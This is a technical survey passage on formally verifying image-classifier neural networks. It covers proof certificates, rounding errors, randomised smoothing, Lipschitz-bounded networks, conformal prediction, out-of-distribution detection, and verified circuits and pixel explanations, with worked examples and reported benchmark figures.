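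Rounding complicates even that check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification within a small tolerance. An input just outside the permitted box could count as a counterexample to a property that was true inside it, so two contradictory answers could both be correct. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly inside the box. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and can refute other tools' proofs. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since ONNX Runtime rounds too.

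### Certificates for proofs

A counterexample is easy to check, but a bare "proved" has to be taken on trust. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, changed Marabou so that it also outputs a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. They explain it with a network whose inputs satisfy 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(b₁)

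b₂ = −2f₁ and y = ReLU(b₂)

The property is that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The certificate divides the search for a counterexample into cases and gives a contradiction for each:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, b₁ is at most 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, y is 0, but a counterexample needs at least 0.25.
- If both are active, b₂ is at least 0, but −2(x₁ − x₂) is at most −2.

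In a real network, a contradiction can involve a great many equations, so the certificate states how to combine them. For the third case, it gives the multipliers −2, 1 and −2 for these equations:

x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0

−2f₁ − b₂ = 0

b₁ − f₁ = 0

The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds the results, which gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. Within the permitted ranges, the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it cannot equal 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable numbers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The verifier has to search for them, but the checker only multiplies, adds and confirms that no case is missing.

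On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou proved 113 of 180 properties, and producing certificates added 5.7 per cent to its running time on average. The full slowdown was greater, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off parts of Marabou that could not yet produce certificates. Of the certificates for more than 1.46 million individual contradictions, 77 failed the check. A slower, more exact solver confirmed Marabou's conclusions in all 77 cases.

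Certificates can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports methods that shrink them by 37 to 82 per cent on average. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) instead proves the property for a simplified network, then adds a proof that the simplification covers all of the original network's behaviour.

The checker must also be trustworthy. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker that calculates without rounding and is written in a language that allows proofs about the checker itself. According to *PICID* (2025), the only formally verified checker lacks basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

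Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, chose a lighter certificate that several verifiers can produce. It records only how the verifier split the problem, and the checker solves each case again. Their checker has 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier, and they tested it on 400 problems with networks of up to millions of parameters. But it hands the arithmetic to Gurobi, and its verdicts are correct only if Gurobi's are. (Marabou's developers suspect that its false proofs in 2023 arose in its interaction with Gurobi.)

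Another option is to prove the verifier itself correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one component of the verifier VeRAPAk. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require certificates eventually.

Even a perfect certificate covers only the equations given to the checker. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording, so the certificate omits that step. The equations also describe the network in real-number arithmetic, so an exact checker confirms soundness in theory but not on hardware. Certificates also do not yet carry over into proofs about whole systems. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) connects network verifiers to general proof software, but its link to the theorem prover Imandra assumes the network's property as an axiom.

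### Making the program match the proof

The most direct remedy would be to verify the program that runs. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers, which model rounding exactly. They wrote 912 test programs in C with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct result for 11 per cent of the programs, an incorrect result for 3 per cent, and no result for the rest. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

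A more practical approach is to fix the order of operations and have the verifier follow it. Szász and colleagues state that bound propagation is then practically sound, provided it also uses the same number format and rounding rules. However, the proof then applies to only one specific system. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports ten runs of a language model on each of seven graphics processors. Results were identical to the last bit across repeated runs on the same chip and between closely related chips such as the H100 and H200, but differed between less closely related ones. A manufacturer that changes its chip or updates a library may therefore have to repeat the verification.

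Integer networks avoid the problem because integer addition is exact as long as the numbers fit the format. For example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1 in any order. Jia and Rinard point out that verification of networks restricted to two values can be both sound and complete. But coarse numbers can reduce accuracy and, as with the traffic sign networks, make proofs harder to find. Converting only part of the computation to integers may not be enough. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) investigates language models that use 8-bit integers but still give different results in different implementations.

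The remaining approach is to widen the bounds by the largest possible rounding error. *TAO* (2025) calculates such limits for each operation in a network. In single precision, an addition or multiplication changes its result by a factor of at most 1 ± u, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a sum of n numbers, the total error is then at most about

(n − 1) × u × (sum of the absolute values)

whatever the order of addition. If 3,072 numbers have absolute values that add up to 100, the error is at most 0.018. For 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, the limit is about 24, which is correct but useless when the answer is 1. A verifier would have to add such errors at every layer and carry them through to the output, so some true properties would become unprovable.

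Jia and Rinard warn against choosing the margin arbitrarily, for example by verifying a network for changes of 0.1 and then claiming robustness for 0.09999. They also note that some fast convolution methods rearrange the arithmetic, and each needs its own error analysis.

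## ImageNet-scale classifiers: guarantees obtained by sampling

When all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph may change at once, a large network usually has too many undecided ReLUs for a verifier to split, and bounds computed without splitting are too loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations.

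Sampling avoids this problem because it only requires running the network, whatever its size or design. But counting errors under random changes proves little. In the earlier example, where a class score is a weighted sum of 3,072 values, a well-chosen change of 0.008 per value raised the score by about 2.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04, so a fragile classifier could look stable even after thousands of random trials.

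Randomised smoothing obtains a real guarantee from samples by replacing the classifier with a different one.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Take any classifier f and add random noise to every value of an image x. The noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independently for each value. The smoothed classifier g outputs the class that f chooses most often for such noisy copies:

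g(x) = the class c for which the probability of f(x + noise) = c is largest

Let p be a lower limit on the probability of that class, with p above 1/2. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image closer to x than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(a) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99 per cent of the area lies below 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two images' pixel values.

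To see why the formula holds, suppose f labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies of x "cat", and an attacker shifts x by δ. Centring the noise on the shifted image makes copies far along the direction of δ more likely and those on the opposite side less likely, by a factor that depends only on their position along that direction. The classifier that loses the most "cat" labels is therefore one that returns "cat" up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and another label beyond it.

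For 99 per cent of the copies to fall on the "cat" side, this boundary must be 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 away from x. If the attacker moves the image 0.5 towards it, the remaining distance is 0.66, or 1.33 standard deviations, and 91 per cent of the copies are still on the "cat" side. The share falls to one half only when the image has moved the full 1.16. In general, after a shift of length |δ| it is at least

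Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ)

which is above 1/2 as long as |δ| is smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a transformer as well as to a small ReLU network. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be proved from p alone, because for every longer shift there is a classifier with the same p whose smoothed prediction changes. A trained network is unlikely to be that worst case, so its true radius is probably larger than R.

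### Estimating p

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues run f on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often f returns that class. From the count they compute a lower confidence limit for p, which has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding the true value. If the limit is not above 1/2, the procedure abstains.

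Using a confidence limit instead of the observed proportion of agreeing copies shortens the radius R. If σ is 0.5 and 9,900 of 10,000 copies agree, the limit is about 0.9865 and R is 1.11 instead of 1.16. Even if all n copies agree, the limit is only 0.001 to the power 1/n, so R cannot exceed 3.20σ with 10,000 copies or 3.81σ with 100,000. Using ten times as many copies raises the maximum by less than a fifth.

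The 0.1 per cent is the maximum chance, for each image, that an unlucky draw of noise produces a false certificate. Someone who chooses the image but cannot predict the noise cannot increase this chance. Across 10,000 certified images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet since 2019

The classifier f has to recognise very noisy pictures, since at σ = 0.5 a typical pixel value is off by more than 100 of the 255 grey levels. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a network on noisy photographs. At the time, smoothing was the only method that gave any such guarantee for full-size ImageNet pictures.

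Many later versions first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of network used to generate images, and then apply an ordinary classifier. The denoiser sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and produces an image unlike the original. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for noise that causes especially harmful errors of this kind and trains the classifier on the resulting images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains a single network, without a separate denoiser, to represent clean and noisy versions of an image in the same way.

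The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at four radii.

| Source | Samples per image | Images tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 500 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* | 100,000 | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | not given |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 100 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

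The progress since 2019 is clear, but it is less clear which of the two recent methods performs better. The figure of 64 per cent comes from 100 test images, so it has a sampling error of about five percentage points. The results also depend on the classifier and the choice of images. Three papers from 2025 tested the same older method, a ready-made denoiser followed by a classifier without special training, and reported 41.4, 52.4 and 54 per cent at a radius of 1.0.

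No single noise level works well at both small and large radii. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), randomized smoothing with a fixed noise level of σ = 0.5 certified 64.4 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 2.0, because 10,000 samples limit the radius to 1.60 at that σ. With σ = 1.0, it certified 24.0 per cent at 2.0 but only 47.8 per cent at 0.5. The paper adds a second smoothed network that picks the noise level for each image. After further training, the combination certified 60.6 per cent at 0.5 and 17.0 per cent at 2.0. It covers both ranges, but certifies fewer images at each radius than the better of the two fixed levels.

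Certifying one image took 110 seconds in 2019. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 100,000 samples each, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The best network in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* takes 1 minute 41 seconds per image. A smaller one takes 6 seconds with 10,000 samples and certifies 45.2 per cent of images at a radius of 1.0. One competing method took 52 minutes per image.

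Classifying an image without computing a radius takes less time. Cohen and colleagues did it in 0.15 seconds with 100 samples, but the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images. With 10,000 samples it abstained on 1 per cent. A car would have to do this sampling on the road, even after certification in the laboratory, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g and not to the plain network f.

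(Researchers have also applied smoothing to the search for circuits, which the next section covers.)

### What the radius means for 150,528 values

A change of 1.16 spread evenly over all 150,528 values alters each one by 1.16/√150,528 = 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level. Making the whole picture one level brighter is a change of √150,528/255 = 1.52, which is outside the guarantee. A change concentrated in fewer values can be more visible. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 allows one value to change by 255 levels, or 100 values by 25 levels each.

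The effect of dimension shows in the radius needed to cover a verifier's box, the set of all images in which each value changes by at most ε. That radius is 388ε. For ε = 2/255 it is 3.04, and at a radius of 3.0 Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29 per cent. For ε = 8/255 it is 12.2. Since 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, and a classifier would be very unlikely to recognise anything through that much noise.

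Cohen and colleagues respond to a related worry, that the same R is less impressive for a larger picture, by pointing out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Suppose each side of a picture has four times as many pixels. Averaging blocks of 16 pixels recovers the smaller picture with a quarter of the noise, so σ and R can be four times as large. But the square root of the number of values also grows fourfold, so the guarantee is neither weaker nor stronger when measured as permitted change per value.

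### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A second way to certify large networks is to limit, during design, how fast their outputs can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if the distance between its outputs for two images is never more than L times the distance between the images. Let M be the margin between its highest and second-highest class scores. For another class to win, the two scores have to meet. The shortest way for that to happen is for one to fall by M/2 and the other to rise by M/2, a distance of M/√2 in the space of scores. The image must therefore change by at least

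M / (√2·L)

This is a complete certificate and takes a single run of the network to compute. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such designs.

The hard part is finding a small L. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid L, but if each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is over a million and the certificate is useless. A large margin is not enough by itself. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz-bounded network's answer was guaranteed up to about 0.24.

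Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and train with a loss that rewards large margins. Attention, the central operation of transformers, does not fit this scheme because its response to a change in the input can grow without limit. Replacements exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

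Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to two billion parameters. Their network replaces convolutions with shifts of the image, which preserve distances, and their training method keeps the matrices orthogonal after each update, apart from small errors that it corrects regularly. They trained separate ImageNet networks for two radii. At a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), the network classified 57.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly and certified 41.2 per cent. At a radius of 1.0, it classified 41.0 per cent correctly and certified 22.4 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent certified by the best earlier Lipschitz-bounded network.

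Smoothing achieves considerably higher certified accuracy than the Lipschitz-bounded network. At a radius of 1.0, it certifies between 51 and 64 per cent. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.1 per cent for smoothing at a radius of 0.14, with 2,000 samples per image. The Lipschitz-bounded network needs one run instead of thousands, and an unlucky sample can't make its certificate wrong. Its accuracy may also catch up somewhat, since Hu and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising with network size. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent.

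The two approaches share the same mathematics. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹(p) for a smoothed classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, however erratic f is. With σ = 0.5, it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If it starts at 2.33, the input must move at least 1.16 before Φ⁻¹(p) reaches zero, where p is 1/2. This distance is the radius found above.

Programming errors can also make Lipschitz certificates wrong. A common algorithm approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which researchers exploited flaws in one certifier. It certified a network as robust on 98.42 per cent of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

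### Conformal prediction

Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds guarantee that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Conformal prediction addresses correctness by turning a network's output into a set of possible answers and limiting how often the set misses the true one.

The method needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in training. Suppose there are 999 of them and the permitted error rate is 5 per cent. The procedure for a classifier is:

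1. For each calibration image, calculate a score that is high when the network does badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct class.
2. Sort the 999 scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new image, output every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.9, the set contains every class that the network gives a probability of at least 0.1. For a photograph rated 60 per cent husky, 35 per cent malamute and 5 per cent wolf, the set contains husky and malamute.

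The number 950 comes from a simple argument about ranks. Together with the new image there are 1,000 scores. If the new image is an ordinary member of the group, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it is no higher than the 950th calibration score is then at least 950 in 1,000. A general formula that Zargarbashi and colleagues use gives the same answer. If m of the n calibration images miss the threshold, the formula requires

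(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.05

With n = 999, m can be at most 49, which leaves 950 images at or below the threshold.

For the braking car, the score can be the error of the distance estimate in metres. If the 950th smallest error is 3 m, the estimate is within 3 m of the true distance for at least 95 per cent of new images. This guarantee has the same form as the premise of the braking proof and does not require anyone to define an obstacle in terms of pixels. A controller can use such a range by choosing only actions that are safe for every value in it, as the section after next describes. But the braking proof needs the limit to hold for every image. At 30 frames per second, the error could exceed the limit in up to 1.5 frames per second on average. To reduce that rate to one frame in a million, the formula requires at least 999,999 calibration images, even if the error is within the limit for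 all of them.

### An average over cases

The 95 per cent is an average over all images that might occur. Suppose 90 per cent of the calibration images show daylight and 10 per cent show night, and the range contains the true distance in 99 per cent of daylight images and 59 per cent of night images. The average is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59 = 95 per cent, so the guarantee holds even though the range misses the true distance in 41 per cent of night images. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage does not imply coverage for a subgroup.

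The 95 per cent coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration images, the long-run coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from 95 per cent by about 0.7 percentage points.

Smoothing's 99.9 per cent confidence holds for each individual image. Zargarbashi and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average, to save time. They use a conformal method to calibrate a quick test that approves or rejects each prediction, so that on average at most 5 per cent of future images are approved even though an attack has changed the answer. At a radius of 0.14, the quick test approved 56.1 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 70.1 per cent for full smoothing. It needed one run of the network instead of 1,950, not counting the 50 runs that choose the class. The measured error was 2.29 per cent, but those errors could be concentrated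 on one kind of image.

### When the calibration images no longer match

The argument about ranks assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Images drawn independently from one unchanging source meet this condition, but it fails when a car is calibrated in summer and driven in November. Successive video frames are also too similar to count as independent draws.

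Even a change in how often each kind of image occurs can break the guarantee. If the car in the example drives only at night, its coverage falls from 95 to 59 per cent, although neither the network nor any kind of image has changed. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested this by drawing a new test set from the same data with different class proportions, and coverage fell below the guaranteed level. The paper's remedy is to collect a new labelled calibration set for each setting, which works if someone notices the setting has changed.

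Several methods try to keep the guarantee when conditions change. One group assumes a limit on the size of the change and raises the threshold to allow for it. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use this approach to prove lower bounds on coverage even without labels from the new conditions, though the sets become larger. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested methods on ImageNet photographs with added noise, motion blur or fog at five levels of severity. Ordinary conformal prediction lost its coverage. Methods with an allowance for change kept more of it, but all of them got worse as severity grew, because a fixed allowance eventually became too small. A larger allowance produces larger sets, and a set with hundreds of classes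 is of little use. Users also have to choose the allowance before they know how severe the change will be.

Another type of adaptive method adjusts itself during use and needs no assumption about the change. It keeps a target error rate a, which starts at 5 per cent, and updates it after each case:

new a = a + γ(0.05 − m)

Here m is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step such as 0.01. Misses lower a and so enlarge the next set. If a drops to zero or below, the method outputs every possible answer and cannot miss. If a reaches 1, it outputs an empty set and is certain to miss. As a result, a always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases then shows that the share of misses differs from 5 per cent by at most

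(1 + γ)/(γT)

With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 cases, this is about one percentage point, whatever the images look like.

The guarantee covers only the average over a long run, so misses can cluster just after conditions change. The method can meet it by answering "any distance is possible", which is true but leaves a car no option except to stop. It also has to learn the true answer after each case. A second sensor such as radar might supply the true distance, but then the guarantee depends on the radar.

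### Whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar images

If the car could tell when an image came from outside its calibrated conditions, it could slow down and hand over control. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) describes it as distinguishing two sources of images, one the detector was trained on and one that appears only in use.

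Perfect detection is impossible in general if some images can come from either of the two sources. For example, a road with black ice can look exactly like the same road when it is wet. If only the wet road belongs to the familiar conditions, a detector that receives only the image must be wrong in one of the two cases.

A second obstacle, present even without overlap, is that the detector has no examples of what it should reject. The "no free lunch" theorem states roughly that no learning method does well on every problem, and the paper extends it to this task. Informally, any detector that accepts the familiar images will usually accept some unfamiliar ones too, and an unknown source may produce exactly those. The paper also identifies cases in which detection can be learned and gives algorithms for them, so the negative result does not rule out useful detectors where engineers know something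 about what may appear.

Conformal calibration can control one of a detector's two error rates. Suppose the detector scores how unusual each image looks and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 950th smallest of 999 calibration scores. It then raises false alarms for at most 5 per cent of familiar images on average. The calibration images contain no information about the other error rate, the share of unfamiliar images that pass without an alarm, which can be as high as 100 per cent.

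## Circuits and explanations with proofs attached

Several groups have tried to combine interpretability with formal proof. Most use a verifier to check an explanation, and one has used an explanation to shorten a proof.

### Circuits that provably match their network

Researchers usually test a circuit on a limited number of images, with the rest of the network switched off, for instance by setting its activations to zero. A circuit can pass and still go wrong on an image that is slightly different. A toy network with one input x shows how:

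h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = h₁ + 10h₂

At x = 0.4, h₂ is 0, so a circuit of h₁ alone gives the same output as the full network, 0.4. At x = 0.6, the circuit outputs 0.6, but the full network outputs 1.6.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the test with a proof. Let G(z) be the output of the full network for an image z, and C(z) the output of the circuit when everything outside it is held at fixed values such as zero. The circuit is input-robust if

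|C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ

for every image z whose pixel values differ by at most ε from one of a few chosen images. For a classifier, the outputs compared are the scores of the correct class. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the toy circuit fails at x = 0.6.

Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the circuit and the full network into a single network that feeds the same image to both. They call this a siamese encoding. The verifier then only has to bound the difference between the two outputs. In the toy case that difference is 10·ReLU(x − 0.5), which reaches 1 at x = 0.6.

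Setting units to zero can be misleading, because zero may be a value that a unit never takes. Suppose the toy network had a third unit that always holds 5 and adds it to the output. Zeroing it would shift the output by 5, so every input-robust circuit would have to include it, although it doesn't react to the input. Patching-robustness avoids this problem. A circuit is patching-robust if its output for a fixed image x stays within δ of G(x) when the units outside it take the values they would have for any image z in a given region. The circuit can now leave out the third unit, since its value is 5 for every z. To check patching-robustness, the verifier again analyses the circuit and the full network as a pair, but the circuit processes x while the full network processes z and passes on the values of the units outside the circuit.

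The search for a circuit is greedy. It starts with the whole network and goes through the units from the last layers to the first. It removes a unit if α,β-CROWN proves that the circuit would still meet the definition without it, and otherwise keeps it.

Hadad and colleagues ran this on four small networks, including a version of TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image (see the next section). Each circuit had to match the network around three images. For comparison, they ran the same search but replaced the proof with a quick test on only those three images. The table gives averages for input-robust circuits.

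| Task | ε | Units in the network | Tested circuit: size | Tested circuits that match across the region | Proved circuit: size | Proved circuit: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 0.001 | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

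(The paper lists 31 units for the digit network, but its layer sizes add up to 34.)

All the proved circuits match across the region because the search removes nothing without a proof. The tested circuits took less than half a second each, but most failed to match across the region. Three images are a weak test, though. A search that also ran an adversarial attack on each candidate would probably have rejected many of the fragile circuits with a fraction of the computation that proofs require. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a match. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct digit keep half of its lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of the tested circuits passed.

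Proved circuits grow with the region they cover. At ε = 0.05, the digit circuits contained 28.8 of 34 units on average, and at ε = 0.01, the TaxiNet circuits contained 7.9 of 8. A circuit of that size is almost the whole network, so it explains very little. The patching-robust circuits for CIFAR-10 kept 65.6 of 72 units and took an hour and a half each.

A greedy search can also miss a smaller circuit. If one unit adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the verifier checks both kinds of robustness at once and two conditions hold. The patching region must include the input region, and any mixture of activations from different images must be one that a single image could cause. Adding units to a faithful circuit then always keeps it faithful, so the final circuit contains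 no smaller faithful circuit.

A smaller circuit made of other units may still exist. To find a minimum size, the researchers collect groups of units that the network cannot lose all at once. Every faithful circuit needs at least one unit from each group. Some of the greedy digit circuits matched this minimum, so no smaller faithful circuits exist for those cases.

The proof shows that the listed units are enough to reproduce the output near three images, but not what those units do. Hadad and colleagues looked into this for a picture of a bird. The proved circuit had a first-layer unit that the tested circuit lacked. This was the proved circuit's only unit in that layer to respond strongly and positively to the lower part of the picture, where most of an adversarial change lay. Based on this one picture, they suggest that the unit may help to stabilise the signal there.

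### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Anani and colleagues address a different weakness: a circuit search can find a different circuit when it is run on other photographs of the same class. Their method applies randomised smoothing to the set of photographs. It deletes each photograph with probability p, runs any existing circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A unit enters the certified circuit if the proportion of searches that select it exceeds a threshold τ. If the searches disagree too much about a unit, the method abstains and leaves it out.

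The guarantee concerns edits, meaning photographs that someone adds, removes or replaces. Suppose two sets differ by r edits. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes every photograph affected, and the searches then run on identical sets. The share of searches that select a unit can therefore differ by at most 1 − pʳ between the two sets. If the share was above τ before the edits, it is above τ − (1 − pʳ) afterwards. This is at least one half as long as

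r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

The certified radius is the largest whole number that satisfies this. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 5.7, so the radius is 5. After any five edits, each unit in the circuit would still win a majority of the searches. (It might no longer reach 95 per cent, so a new run with the same threshold could abstain on it.)

Deleting nine photographs out of ten leaves few for the circuit search, and for ImageNet Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6, which gives a radius of only 1. They tested circuits for 100 classes in ResNet-101, a much larger network than any in the table above. At its best size, a certified circuit running alone recognised 95 per cent of the photographs of its class, using 34 per cent of the units. Circuits from the same search without certification recognised 83 per cent, using 70 per cent of the units.

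The full network recognised only 78 per cent. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard photographs, it recognised 7 per cent and the certified circuits recognised 94 per cent. Such a large improvement from deleting units is suspicious. As with the zebra circuits earlier, the test uses only photographs of the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent. Anani and colleagues believe certification removes misleading cues. In the circuit for digital watches, for example, the units on which the method abstained responded mainly to hands and wrists. This supports their explanation, but the accuracy figures alone cannot confirm it.

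The guarantee does not cover faithfulness either. A search that returned the same ten units for any set of photographs would be certified at every radius, even if those units did nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that a given circuit matches the network as the image varies, whereas Anani and colleagues prove that the choice of units is stable as the set of examples varies. An engineer relying on a circuit needs both properties. No published method appears to provide both for a network the size of ResNet-101, because proving faithfulness requires a verifier that can handle a network that large.

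### Pixels that provably fix the answer

A greedy search with a verifier also works on the pixels of an image. A set A of pixels in an image x is a formal, or abductive, explanation if the network gives the same answer for every image that agrees with x on A and differs from it by at most ε elsewhere. The explanation is minimal if removing any one pixel from A breaks the guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls this a "minimal sufficient explanation". If the network is locally robust at x, the empty set is an explanation, because no pixel needs to stay fixed.

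*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) illustrates the search on an image with nine pixels. The verifier first checks whether the network's answer can change if only pixel 1 varies. The answer cannot change, so pixel 1 is left free to vary in later checks. Pixels 2 and 3 also turn out to be free. When pixel 4 varies together with the first three, the verifier finds an image with a different answer, so pixel 4 must stay fixed. Pixels 4, 5 and 8 ultimately form the explanation, and each has a counterexample that shows how the answer could change if that pixel were not fixed.

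On handwritten digits with ε at 5 per cent of the brightness range, VeriX needed an average of 175 seconds and fixed 181 of the 784 pixels. On traffic signs it needed 854 seconds and fixed 357 pixels, even though ε was only 0.5 per cent. These explanations are minimal but rarely the smallest possible, and their size depends heavily on the order in which the program tries the pixels. With a random order, the digit explanations had 294 pixels instead of 181.

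Two successors improved on this. VeriX+, from *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), uses bound propagation to choose a better order and tests pixels in batches. This made explanations 38 per cent smaller on traffic signs and cut the time by 90 per cent on digits. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) needs no fixed order. It uses linear bounds to calculate the most that each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead, then adds these amounts up, because two pixels that are harmless separately may change the answer together. If the lead is 2 and each of 190 pixels could reduce it by at most 0.01, the total is at most 1.9 and the program can free all 190 at once. It then recomputes the bounds and repeats the process.

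| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: time | FAME: pixels | FAME: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Its bounds are loose, so its explanations are valid but not always minimal. On the convolutional digit network, a final run of VeriX+ reduced the average explanation from 122 to 114 pixels and raised the time to 34 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for the kind of 72-unit CIFAR-10 network in which Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits. Boumazouza's team believes these are the first formal explanations for such a complex design.

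Wu, Wu and Barrett compared VeriX with Anchors, a popular method that provides no proofs. They kept the pixels that Anchors marked as decisive and replaced the rest with parts of other images. Over 1,000 such replacements per image, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic sign explanations held every time. They report 100 per cent for VeriX, but that figure applies only to changes of at most ε. Replacing the whole background is a far larger change, and the proof does not show that a VeriX explanation would hold under it.

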